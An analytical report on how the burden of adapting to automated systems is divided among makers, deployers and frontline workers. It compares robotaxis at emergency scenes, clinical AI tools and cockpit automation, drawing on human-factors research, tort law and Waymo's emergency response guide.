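# Who should adapt when AI systems meet frontline workers: emergency responders, clinicians and pilots

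## The workers, the systems and the ways either side can adapt

When an automated system fails or behaves oddly in an emergency, the maker, the deployer or the frontline worker has to adjust. The maker is the company that designs and builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, such as a hospital or an airline. The frontline worker is the police officer, nurse or pilot who has to act on the spot while the system is present. Adjusting takes time, money and attention and sometimes reduces safety, and together these make up the burden of adaptation. This burden is divided differently for driverless cars at emergency scenes, AI tools in hospitals and automation in airliners.

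In 2026, a natural gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building killed three people and injured five. While fire engines were still arriving, a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, found an empty driverless taxi partly blocking their route. DeLatte (2026) reported on his body camera video on 4 June in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, and Baker describes what happened in *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion*. Banda shouted at the car to go forward, then pressed the rider support button and reached an employee of Waymo, the company that runs the car, who told him the "system seems to be having a minor issue". Banda offered to move the car himself, so the employee unlocked it and he drove it to a safe spot. Banda said another engine was by then coming down the street with hoses.

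At a scene like this one, each party has some options beforehand and others once the fire has started.

| | Before the fire | During the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Build software that recognises sirens, smoke and cones and drives clear of them; fit a control that lets an officer move the car without a phone call | Very little, since engineers cannot rewrite the software in a minute |
| Deployer | Decide where and when the cars run; staff a hotline; write instructions for emergency crews and offer training | Answer at once; unlock or move the car; keep the rest of the fleet away; send someone to fetch it |
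| Police and fire crews | Read the instructions; take the training; keep the phone number to hand | Find the right button; talk to the company; drive the car away or go round it |

The maker can help almost only before an emergency. Once the fire engines are on their way, only the deployer's staff and the crew can do anything, and if the staff are slow, the crew has to handle the problem alone. If an engineering team put off a fix a year earlier, whoever is standing next to the car has to deal with the result.

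### Who stands where in the three settings

A robotaxi company usually both makes and deploys its system. Waymo puts its driving system into cars from manufacturers such as Jaguar, runs the taxi service, and employs the people who answer the phone, so one firm weighs the cost of better software against the cost of more staff. After the US road-safety regulator complained in July 2026 about robotaxis at emergency scenes, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reported that the companies could either improve the technology or employ more remote staff who could get vehicles out of the way quickly. Doing neither would cost the companies less, but would leave the police to move the cars.

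In a hospital, a vendor builds the tool, the hospital buys it and decides who sees its output, and a nurse or doctor acts on what appears on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before independent researchers evaluated it and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians could hardly have noticed, because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a whole population. The hospitals and the vendor were much better placed to check.

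An airline is in the same middle position, between the aircraft manufacturer and the pilot. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) used surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and conversations to describe how people at each level saw cockpit automation. Each group had a reason to think someone else should adjust. Woods and Sarter paraphrased the training managers' complaint as "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Some designers answered, in effect, "We only provided what the customer asked for!"

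### Users and non-users

Pilots and clinicians are users of AI systems. They work with the system as part of their job, and the employer that chose it also trains them for their work and pays for their time. Police officers, firefighters and paramedics are non-users where robotaxis are concerned. They encounter the car because another organisation put it on the street, and they neither chose it nor are paid to learn how to deal with it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing both the development and the operation" of automated vehicles.

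The two groups also differ in how much control they have. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, and a nurse can usually override an alert. Banda could not move the car until a company employee released it.

Users of a system don't always get enough preparation. Woods and Sarter found that airlines were under competitive pressure to cut training, so when teaching methods improved, companies tended to shorten training instead of preparing crews better. Non-users don't all get the same attention either. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Texas transport department, includes reports from some roadside-assistance crews that they had not received the joint training that driverless-vehicle companies gave to other responders.

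### Six ways to adapt

The possible adjustments fall into six kinds, starting with changes the system's maker can make and ending with changes the worker can make. This order roughly follows the hierarchy of controls, an occupational-safety ranking that puts removing a hazard or engineering it out above procedures and training, because no one has to remember how to avoid a hazard that has been removed.

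Redesign changes the system itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration demanded this in July 2026, when its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that failing to detect and respond to emergency scenes is a "functional insufficiency" and that such scenes are not rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026). Redesign can also make a machine easier to handle for people who don't know it. Responders told Trefz and colleagues that they wanted conspicuous markings and the operator's contact details on every vehicle, though industry representatives worried that other motorists would drive strangely around a marked car. In a cockpit, redesign might mean a clearer display of what the autopilot is about to do, and in a hospital, refitting a model to local patients. One good fix helps every worker who meets the system, but redesign is slow, and the maker first has to accept that the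 design is at fault.

A deployer can also leave the system as it is and limit where and when it runs. For a robotaxi fleet the main tool is a geofence, a boundary the cars will not cross, and officials in Austin want companies to draw geofences faster in emergencies, according to the Austin Chronicle. The company can also suspend service entirely. After a power cut stalled Waymo's cars around San Francisco in December 2025, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman thought the company should have done so as soon as its cars began having trouble (Fortune, 2025). Airlines set similar limits by policy. "Well, we don't use those features or capabilities," training managers told Woods and Sarter. Such limits mean lost fares or unused features, and they help only if somebody notices the trouble early enough.

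Standby staff are people whom the deployer pays to step in. Robotaxi companies call the main form remote assistance, in which employees at a distance advise the vehicle or speak with people around it. All seven US companies that answered questions for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) use such staff, but none would disclose how often they step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for roughly 43 vehicles. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests from the driving software, which can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Without knowing how often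 the cars need help, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents are enough.

The arrangement is also weakest when many cars need help at once. Smith points out that a power cut can take down the wireless links on which remote help depends, and that a badly managed queue of requests can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that a surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout had slowed both its remote assistance and its hotline for emergency crews. Airlines solve the staffing problem by paying pilots to sit at the controls whether or not the automation needs them, so the standby worker is also the frontline worker.

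Written procedures cost a company little to produce, but they require attention from every reader. For driverless cars, these procedures appear in a first responder interaction plan, in which a company tells emergency services how to deal with its vehicles. California calls it a law enforcement interaction plan. Waymo alone publishes separate guides for its Jaguar and its newer Ojai vehicle, and a further protocol for California. Trefz and colleagues warn that as more companies and vehicles arrive without a common standard, there may be more variations than responders can keep track of. Hospitals and airlines also use written protocols and checklists, but their staff read them on paid time and for equipment they use regularly.

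Training teaches workers the written procedures. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. It also built an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which GHSA (2025) announced for police, fire and ambulance crews and tow-truck operators. The course has three modules and takes about 30 minutes, according to *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*. The company pays for the material, and the public agencies generally pay for their staff's time. A federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026 would require the companies to provide response plans and a 24-hour hotline, but it includes no extra money for public safety agencies, whose staff would need more training, as KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reported. Pilots, by contrast, take a full course when they move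 to a new aircraft type and refreshers afterwards, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a certain number of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

Workers have to improvise the rest, as Banda did when he talked his way into the driver's seat. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, tend to see this improvisation as a strength as well as a last resort. *The ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this argument, calling human variability "an indispensable asset" without which few of the field's usual remedies would work. Similarly, Woods and Sarter found that poorly designed automation in airliners led to few bad outcomes because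 skilled crews worked around it. But when pilots keep compensating for a fault, it causes few accidents, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix it.

Improvisation also takes people away from other work at bad moments. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle holds that the greater the trouble, the more information people must handle to cope with it, so a clumsy machine adds work just when they have the least attention to spare. In testimony quoted by Futurism, San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that officers and responders "are having to be the ones to physically move" Waymo's cars. By the March hearing, Waymo agreed with city officials that it relied too much on emergency crews to move them.

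### Rules in the cockpit, learned models elsewhere

Much cockpit automation is rule-based and involves no machine learning. For example, engineers wrote a rule that the autopilot levels off if the crew has selected a certain mode and the aircraft reaches a certain altitude. Robotaxi software and many of the newer hospital tools rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to large numbers of examples rather than writing a rule for each case. This report still includes aviation because it has the longest record of investigated accidents.

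Some of the aviation evidence may not carry over to medicine and emergency response. A pilot can in principle learn an autopilot's rules, and an investigator can work out afterwards which rule applied. Nobody can give a nurse an equivalent set of rules for a learned model, and the model's accuracy can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if the software stays the same. The aviation evidence also concerns trained users, so it applies more directly to clinicians than to firefighters.

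Coordination between people and AI systems probably breaks down in much the same way as it does with older automation. Woods and Sarter found that the potential for trouble was greatest when a system acts without a new instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it will do next. None of these conditions depends on whether the software follows rules or learned patterns. Woods and Sarter also saw similar problems in studies of physicians working with computer systems in critical care. A police officer dealing with a stalled robotaxi can face all three conditions at once.

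An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Woods and Sarter found that airline crews mostly discovered these surprises from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when the plane flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off. By then they may have little time to recover.

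Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of any, over other evidence. When a worker fails to act because no warning came, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls this an omission error. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, covers cases in which clinicians treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. Sánchez's search found only one study that measured it directly among doctors using AI, a before-and-after comparison of endoscopists in Poland. Automation bias and deskilling come from relying on a system, so they are mainly hazards for pilots and clinicians. A firefighter who has never relied on a robotaxi has no skill to lose to it, but can still be surprised by one at their first encounter.

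## Arguments for putting the burden on designers, deployers or workers

The best-known argument for putting the burden on designers also begins with unused skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mostly about process plants such as nuclear power stations, though she took some examples from the flight deck. Her starting point was that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks can be an arbitrary mix, and designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Most consist of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

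Taking over gets harder the less often operators do it. An operator who used to run the plant by hand loses fine timing after a long spell of monitoring. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use most. Yet operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill and fewer distractions than usual. Someone who has to take over in seconds also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

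Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. When engineers choose a computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

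If designers have created a job that nobody can do, they ought to change the job. Bainbridge argued this most firmly for processes that can fail within seconds and without warning. For these she wanted a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

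For slower failures, though, Bainbridge's own remedies would demand a lot of deployers and workers. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might need the greatest spending on training. Her argument does not favour going back to manual control. In one experiment she cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish criticises how people assign blame when automation fails but accepts that it has made flying significantly safer. Bainbridge's argument shows that designers' choices determine how much practice and attention others will have to supply, though it does not make designers responsible for everything.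 *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies persisted.

A police officer at a stalled robotaxi ends up in the same position more directly, taking over the car just when its software cannot cope.

### Design before training and warnings

The hierarchy of controls leads to a similar conclusion. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's workplace-safety research institute, sets out the full five tiers: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. Training is an administrative control, as are job rotation and rest breaks, and it takes continuing effort from workers and supervisors. For a robotaxi, keeping the car out of the area would count as elimination, and software that drives it clear of a fire scene would be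 an engineering control. Responder guides and online courses are administrative controls, in the fourth tier.

The hierarchy of controls suits a toxic solvent better than it suits automation. An autopilot or a sepsis alert is often already an engineering control, installed to reduce human error, and it brought new hazards. NIOSH advises employers to compare the risks of any substitute with those of the original. Some professionals also object to treating the hierarchy as a fixed rule. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, presents it as one version of a flexible concept, and NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to Hearing Loss Control* (2024) advises that employers may need several controls at once, because isolating a noisy machine does not protect workers from nearby chemicals that also damage hearing.

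In practice, the hierarchy is harder to apply when no single employer controls both the hazard and the workers. Airlines and hospitals come fairly close to controlling both. A fire department doesn't, because the robotaxi company controls the car. The department can train its crews, but only the company or a regulator can act on the upper tiers.

American product-liability law also favors safer design over warnings. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of case law that courts may adopt, treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. Comment l to section 2 adds that a warning cannot replace a reasonably safe design. If a company can reasonably design out a risk, and a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place, the company must change the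 design.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a finding that a tyre's design was defective despite its warning label. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was leaning over a 16-inch tyre while inflating it on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. The label warned in bright colours, with a picture, against both the mismatch and the leaning. Martinez thought the rim was 16 inches because a tyre of that size had just come off it. Evidence at trial showed that the tyre's steel-wired edge could break at about 60 pounds per square inch, while a stronger version, which competitors had adopted by the early 1980s, would hold to at least 130. The jury put the whole responsibility on Goodrich.

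The majority relied on comment l's points that warnings may not reach people, and that people may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow them. It also quoted the *Restatement*'s example of a worker who loses his balance on the back step of a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor, despite a warning in large red letters that could not have stopped him from slipping. The Martinez case also matters for deployers because the label told mechanics to use a safety cage or an extension hose, but there was no evidence that the workshop had either.

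Justice Nathan Hecht, dissenting, made the best case for warnings. He argued that a mechanic who obeyed the label could not be hurt in this way, whereas the stronger edge only raised the pressure at which the tyre would burst. Goodrich had sold thousands of labelled tyres, and the record showed only one other claim of injury. Redesigning the tyre for one or two careless mechanics, he argued, would make careful buyers pay more. This is persuasive for a man who had changed about a thousand tyres and had seen the label, but much less so for a firefighter who is hurrying towards a burning building and has never seen the company's guide. The firefighter's position is closer to that of the worker on the garbage truck.

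The rule also places a heavy burden of proof on claimants. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the *Restatement* as its reporters, explain in *Fixing Failure to Warn* (2015) that most American courts require a specific alternative design that was available when the company distributed the product. The claimant must show that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe and that including it would have reduced or prevented the harm. A claimant could fairly easily specify an outside handle that releases a stalled car. Specifying a system that recognises fire scenes better would be harder, because the claimant would have to identify what change to a learned model would have worked. If no reasonable alternative exists, adequate warnings will normally be enough, which returns the burden to the people who have to read them.

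### Whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, proposed a test that doesn't favour makers, deployers or workers in advance. As Posner (2005) summarises it in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. To do so, it should put legal responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider". With the Epic Sepsis Model, that was probably the vendor or the hospital. With a robotaxi near a fire, it may be the deployer, which can redraw a geofence at the cost of some fares.

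A hypothetical example shows how the answer can shift. Suppose a redesign costs D once and lasts Y years. The alternative is to train N workers for h hours a year at an hourly cost of w. Training leaves some failures: workers have E encounters a year with the system, a share p of them go wrong, and each of those costs L on average. If the redesign removes the problem completely, it is cheaper when

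D ÷ Y < (N × h × w) + (E × p × L).

As an invented example, suppose a redesign costs $20 million (D) spread over five years (Y), or $4 million a year. Training 10,000 workers for two hours a year each, at $50 an hour, costs $1 million a year. If those workers together have 1,000 encounters a year and 5% go wrong at $20,000 each, the remaining losses are another $1 million a year.

| Hypothetical case | Redesign, per year | Training, per year | Remaining losses, per year | Cheaper option |
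|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4m | $1m | $1m | Training |
| 100,000 workers | $4m | $10m | $1m | Redesign |
| Five makers with five different systems | $20m | $5m | $1m | Training |
| 20 encounters a year, half going wrong | $4m | $1m | $0.2m | Training, but see below |
| One failure in 100 costs a life | $4m | $1m | $4.5m | Redesign |

The number of workers matters most, because a redesign costs the same however many people it protects. With the other figures unchanged, redesign becomes cheaper above 30,000 workers. NIOSH likewise says engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect several workers.

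Five makers with different systems need five redesigns, but the workers also need five courses, so the break-even point rises only from 30,000 workers to 38,000. A common standard would make a bigger difference. If all five makers fitted the same outside control, each worker would need one lesson instead of five, and the training cost would drop back to $1 million.

Both options work poorly when encounters are rare. With 20 encounters a year, only about one worker in 500 meets the system, so training costs $50,000 per encounter. Workers will also have forgotten much of the lesson, so the table assumes that half of these encounters go wrong even after training. If 60% would go wrong without training, the course saves $40,000 a year and costs $1 million. A phone line staffed by people who handle such calls every day would be a better choice, and it puts the burden on the deployer. It helps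 only if the failure leaves time for a call.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the worst outcomes. Posner reports that economists' estimates of the value of a life, which they infer from how much money people accept to take small risks, range from about $4 million to $9 million, with a median of $7 million. If one failure in 100 kills someone, that adds $70,000 to the average cost of a failure and makes the redesign worthwhile. Nobody has good figures for how often a blocked fire engine leads to a death.

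Posner mainly criticises Calabresi for reasoning from first principles without checking how the existing system worked. For example, Calabresi asserted that workers' compensation had greatly reduced workplace accidents. Posner replies that it is unclear whether it made any systematic difference, and that it may even have made workers less careful. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's doubt that, while technology keeps changing, courts can identify which party could avoid an accident more cheaply. This is a serious problem for robotaxis because a software fix that is expensive this year may be cheap next year.

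*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) had offered a partial answer. Under its test, a court asks which party was better placed to compare the costs and act on the result, rather than comparing them itself. A company with logs of every stoppage is far better placed to do this than a fire captain who has encountered two of its cars.

### When the public pays

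A maker deciding whether to redesign does not bear all the costs in the table. If cities pay for the training and residents suffer the delays, doing nothing costs the maker little in any row. Economists call costs that fall on people outside the decision externalities.

Vickrey's 1968 critique, *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance*, gives the example of a car that breaks down at a narrow point in heavy traffic. The delay costs other motorists many hundreds of dollars in total, but nobody compensates them because paying each one a dollar or so is impractical. Vickrey also cited a Michigan study of road accidents in 1958, which found losses of $178.2 million and expected compensation of only $93.6 million. He regarded the shortfall as a subsidy to the car where the uncompensated victims were pedestrians or roadside property owners.

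People who don't bear the losses from accidents do too much of the activity that causes them. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) explains that they continue until doing more brings them no further benefit, but society would be better off if they stopped once the extra benefit only just covered the extra losses. For robotaxis, this suggests that a company that doesn't bear crash losses will put too many cars on the road at bad times, even if it runs each one carefully. An article from the Cato Institute uses similar reasoning to argue that carmakers should bear the cost of crashes, much of which now falls on medical and disability insurers or taxpayers.

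Emergency services are a difficult case because American courts have generally refused to let a city charge a careless party for an emergency response unless a statute allows it. In 1983, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Flagstaff, Arizona, for the cost of responding to an emergency involving a railway's tank cars. The usual justification is that taxpayers have already agreed to share the cost of fire and police protection, and that people who fear a bill may hesitate to call for help. This is a good reason not to charge a household for a kitchen fire, but a weaker one for a company whose driverless cars repeatedly take up crews' time at other people's emergencies, since the company isn't the one deciding whether to call.

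Vickrey argued that everyone whose different choice would have prevented an accident should face its full cost, even if that meant charging for it twice, so that each has a reason to take care. He also separated the amount an injurer should pay from the amount victims should receive. On that view, a city could charge a company for each blocked emergency scene without calculating what every delayed resident had lost, and fire crews would still have a reason to find another way around.

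### Why safety depends on workers' adjustments

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research whose founders include Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, makes the strongest case for relying on workers. Its proponents argue that work as people do it differs from work as managers and designers imagine it. No designer can foresee every combination of weather, equipment and human behaviour, so workers adjust what they do to fit the situation. These adjustments usually succeed and go unnoticed, but when one contributes to an accident, investigators describe it as an error. An organisation that removes workers' room to adjust may therefore become less safe.

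Bainbridge wrote that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. According to *The ironies of human factors*, practitioners tend to use training, procedures, design and automation to eliminate or control the variability that lets operators adjust to situations the procedures don't cover.

But even if workers will always have to adjust, it does not follow that they should bear the burden. A hospital could accept the premises of resilience engineering and conclude that it should employ more nurses and give them time to question an alert. Hollnagel and Woods would probably agree, since they want organisations to invest in people's capacity to adapt. Companies could still use the argument that adjustment is unavoidable to excuse a poor product.

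The argument also depends on workers having the experience and authority to adjust. Pilots usually have both. In Dallas, Banda lacked the authority until Waymo unlocked the car. For workers who don't use the system themselves, the argument is therefore a reason to demand better controls from the maker.

### Two legal doctrines that rely on professionals

American law already leaves some risks with professionals on the ground that they can handle them better. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company normally meets its duty to warn by informing the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. The reasoning is that patients can get the drug only through a doctor, who knows their history and can weigh the risks for them. If the warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

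Applying the learned intermediary doctrine to AI tools would place a heavy burden on clinicians. Drug labels list known side effects and when not to prescribe, but a doctor looking at a risk score may see only a number, with no sign of how often the tool is wrong. A doctor without that information isn't a learned intermediary in the sense the doctrine requires. The *Restatement* addresses a similar problem with drugs and devices by requiring a manufacturer to warn patients directly if it knows that health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk. An equivalent rule for AI tools might require manufacturers to give hospitals local accuracy figures before relying on a doctor's judgment.

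The firefighter's rule, in the states that apply it, generally bars a firefighter or police officer from suing the person whose carelessness caused the emergency they responded to. Courts have reasoned that the public pays these workers to face such dangers and compensates them for injuries, and that people should not be afraid to call for help. Some states have narrowed or abolished the rule, partly because it leaves a firefighter with fewer rights than a passer-by hurt by the same negligence.

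Even where the rule survives, it fits robotaxis badly. It generally covers the hazard that prompted the call. At the Dallas explosion that hazard was the gas, and the car was a separate obstacle that a company had sent there. A firefighter injured while getting around the car would have a good argument that the rule did not apply. The company's position would be better if the crew had come to put out a fire in the robotaxi itself. In both cases the rule concerns injuries, so it gives no reason why crews should also spend time learning about a company's cars and moving them.

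### Where the blame falls

Workers can also take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. She argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the system had too much water, so they shut off pumps that should have kept running. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

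Aviation rules can produce the same effect. Elish notes that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take control. If a confused handover then causes a crash, the autopilot still officially worked, so the failure can only be the pilot's. Her example from the road is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the woman, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

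Elish does not think this happens in every system. After the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The facts had emerged slowly, the fault was in the software, and technicians could not have known anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. Elish is writing about public perceptions, which may differ from legal liability. The concept also does not determine how much blame an operator deserves. Police said the Uber driver had been streaming a television show, which is hard to attribute to the design of the car.

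The idea describes pilots well and could easily describe a doctor who signs off on an AI tool's recommendation. Elish also applies it to people who don't use the system. When human drivers repeatedly rear-ended Google's test cars, reports held the drivers responsible, although she thinks the cars may have been driving in ways that other people did not expect.

It fits emergency responders less well so far. Nobody seems to have blamed Banda for the blocked road in Dallas. The headlines named Waymo, and federal regulators addressed their July 2026 complaint to the developers. An empty car blocking a fire engine is an obvious failure, and the officer clearly arrived afterward. Responders have mostly been left with extra work, and the criticism has gone to the companies. That could change once an officer moves a car and hits someone, or a crew loses time by pressing the wrong button. The company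 could then point to its published instructions, and more detailed instructions would make it easier to find a step the crew missed.

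## What responder guides ask police and fire crews to do

The instructions that robotaxi companies write for emergency crews show which jobs the companies expect the crews to do. Trefz and colleagues compared nine companies' plans for their Texas study and scored Waymo's highest. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car. The guide is about 35 pages long and includes material from Jaguar's instructions for rescuers. Waymo wrote it for trained responders and assumes they have "a professional-level background" in dealing with emergencies, including damaged vehicles.

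### From finding the car to cutting its cables

A crew first has to recognise the car. Waymo tells them to look for white paint, a roof-mounted sensor unit with a blue band, smaller sensor housings around the body and the company's name on the side. They also need the licence plate number, which Waymo's staff will ask for on the phone. They look through the windows or ring Waymo to find out whether anyone is inside.

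Next they have to make sure the car will not drive off. It will stay where it is if an airbag has gone off, a door is open, the gear selector is in Park or the parking brake is on. The selector and brake can't be operated by hand in autonomous mode, so if no airbag has gone off, the crew's practical choice is to open a door. They should keep at least one door open until they have switched the car off or cut its 12-volt power. If the doors are locked and the crew needs to get in at once, Waymo tells them to break a window. If there is time, and no sign of smoke, fire or a heating battery, they can ask Waymo's staff to unlock the doors remotely. Waymo also recommends chocking the wheels, because the car can still roll when it cannot drive itself.

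An open door stops the car but leaves it in the road, and an officer can't drive it away until Waymo releases it. The officer can phone a 24-hour hotline, using the number in the guide or a QR code on the front side windows, or press one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel. Despite their name, these buttons only start a call with Waymo's staff, and an officer who finds the doors locked has to phone first or break in to reach them. Hotline callers give their name and agency and the car's number, plate and location, then ask the staff to authorise manual mode. They may have to verify their identity first.

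The officer confirms that the car is out of autonomous mode by checking whether the gears shift or the start-stop button turns the car on or off. At a 2024 meeting organised by Trefz and colleagues, responders and companies discussed indicator lights that would show this at a glance.

If the start-stop button still does nothing, the crew can cut the power. They open the hood, remove a trim panel, cut a section out of each of two cables in the 12-volt system and cover the ends to prevent sparks. They can also lift the rear seat, remove a foam cover and turn a key that disconnects the high-voltage battery.

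In its cable instructions, Waymo tells crews to open the hood, the trunk and all the doors before they cut anything, but the trunk latch does not work in autonomous mode. A crew that cannot reach Waymo therefore cannot follow the instructions in full. The same page also refers readers to the wrong page for a picture of the hood release. Cutting the cables also leaves the car stuck in Park, because it needs 12-volt power to shift.

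| Task | Can a crew do it without Waymo's staff? |
|---|---|
| Recognise the car and look for passengers | Yes |
| Stop it driving off | Yes, by opening a door, or breaking a window if the doors are locked |
| Unlock the doors without damage | No |
| Shift gears or release the parking brake | No, while the car is in autonomous mode |
| Drive it away | No |
| Turn it off with the start-stop button | No, while the car is in autonomous mode |
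| Open the trunk | No, while the car is in autonomous mode |
| Cut the 12-volt cables | Yes, except for opening the trunk first |
| Disconnect the high-voltage battery | Yes, once inside |
| Force it out of the road | Yes, but probably with damage to the sensors |

A crew working alone can stop a Waymo, but probably cannot move it without damaging it. Waymo allows for this in a note on the towing page, where it tells crews who cannot reach the company in an emergency to move the car by "appropriate means". The note should be more prominent, since it could matter a good deal to a fire captain deciding whether to push a robotaxi aside.

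In other cases, responders depend on staff answering quickly. Waymo gives no target answer time in the guide. Long waits to reach remote staff were a common complaint about driverless vehicles at the 2024 meeting, though not about Waymo specifically.

There is a good reason to make officers ask for manual mode: if anyone could switch a driverless car to it by pressing a button, so could a thief or someone who wanted to harm a passenger. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), Matt McElearney, a captain in the Austin Fire Department, called for rules that would give responders more authority to "take control" of the vehicles in emergencies, and for cybersecurity rules to keep bad actors from taking them over. A physical key that only emergency services held might meet both demands. But unless the companies agreed on one design, crews would have to carry a different key for each company.

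### How much the car and the company do

Waymo also assigns part of the work to its car and staff. It designs the car to yield to emergency vehicles, pull over for a police car with flashing lights and follow responders' customary instructions. After a collision, the car stops and alerts staff, who call 911 if necessary and can send a roadside team. If all this worked every time, crews would seldom need the guide. But McElearney told Axios that responders had repeatedly reported problems such as driverless vehicles failing to recognise hand signals, though he did not single out Waymo.

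Other companies divide the work differently. Trefz and colleagues found that an early draft from Volkswagen heavily emphasized waiting for company representatives to arrive. Waiting requires less of a crew, but it doesn't help when the car is blocking their fire engine.

Texas law requires companies to file a plan specifying how emergency workers "should interact with the automated motor vehicle", according to the state motor vehicle department's page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Trefz and colleagues suggested that interaction plans should instead explain how the company and its vehicles will deal with responders, and that a separate emergency response guide should cover the responders' own steps. They found that companies mixed up the two documents. Some put essential information, such as where to find the car's registration, only in the plan, although crews were more likely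 to have the guide.

Crews may not have either document with them. In August 2024, police in Culver City, California, issued their own bulletin, *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), which told officers that the full guidebook was in the watch commander's office. An officer beside a stalled car would have to remember the steps or ask the station to read them out. Waymo updated the guide in March 2025, so a printed copy from 2024 would now be out of date. The *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, warns that printed copies "are not controlled", meaning that nobody guarantees they are current.

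### How the Texas researchers scored nine plans

Trefz and colleagues asked companies testing or running driverless vehicles in Texas for their plans, which the state did not yet require. Seven companies supplied a plan, five could not share theirs, and six did not respond or could not be reached. The researchers found two more plans in public sources. Several team members then independently scored each plan against three standards.

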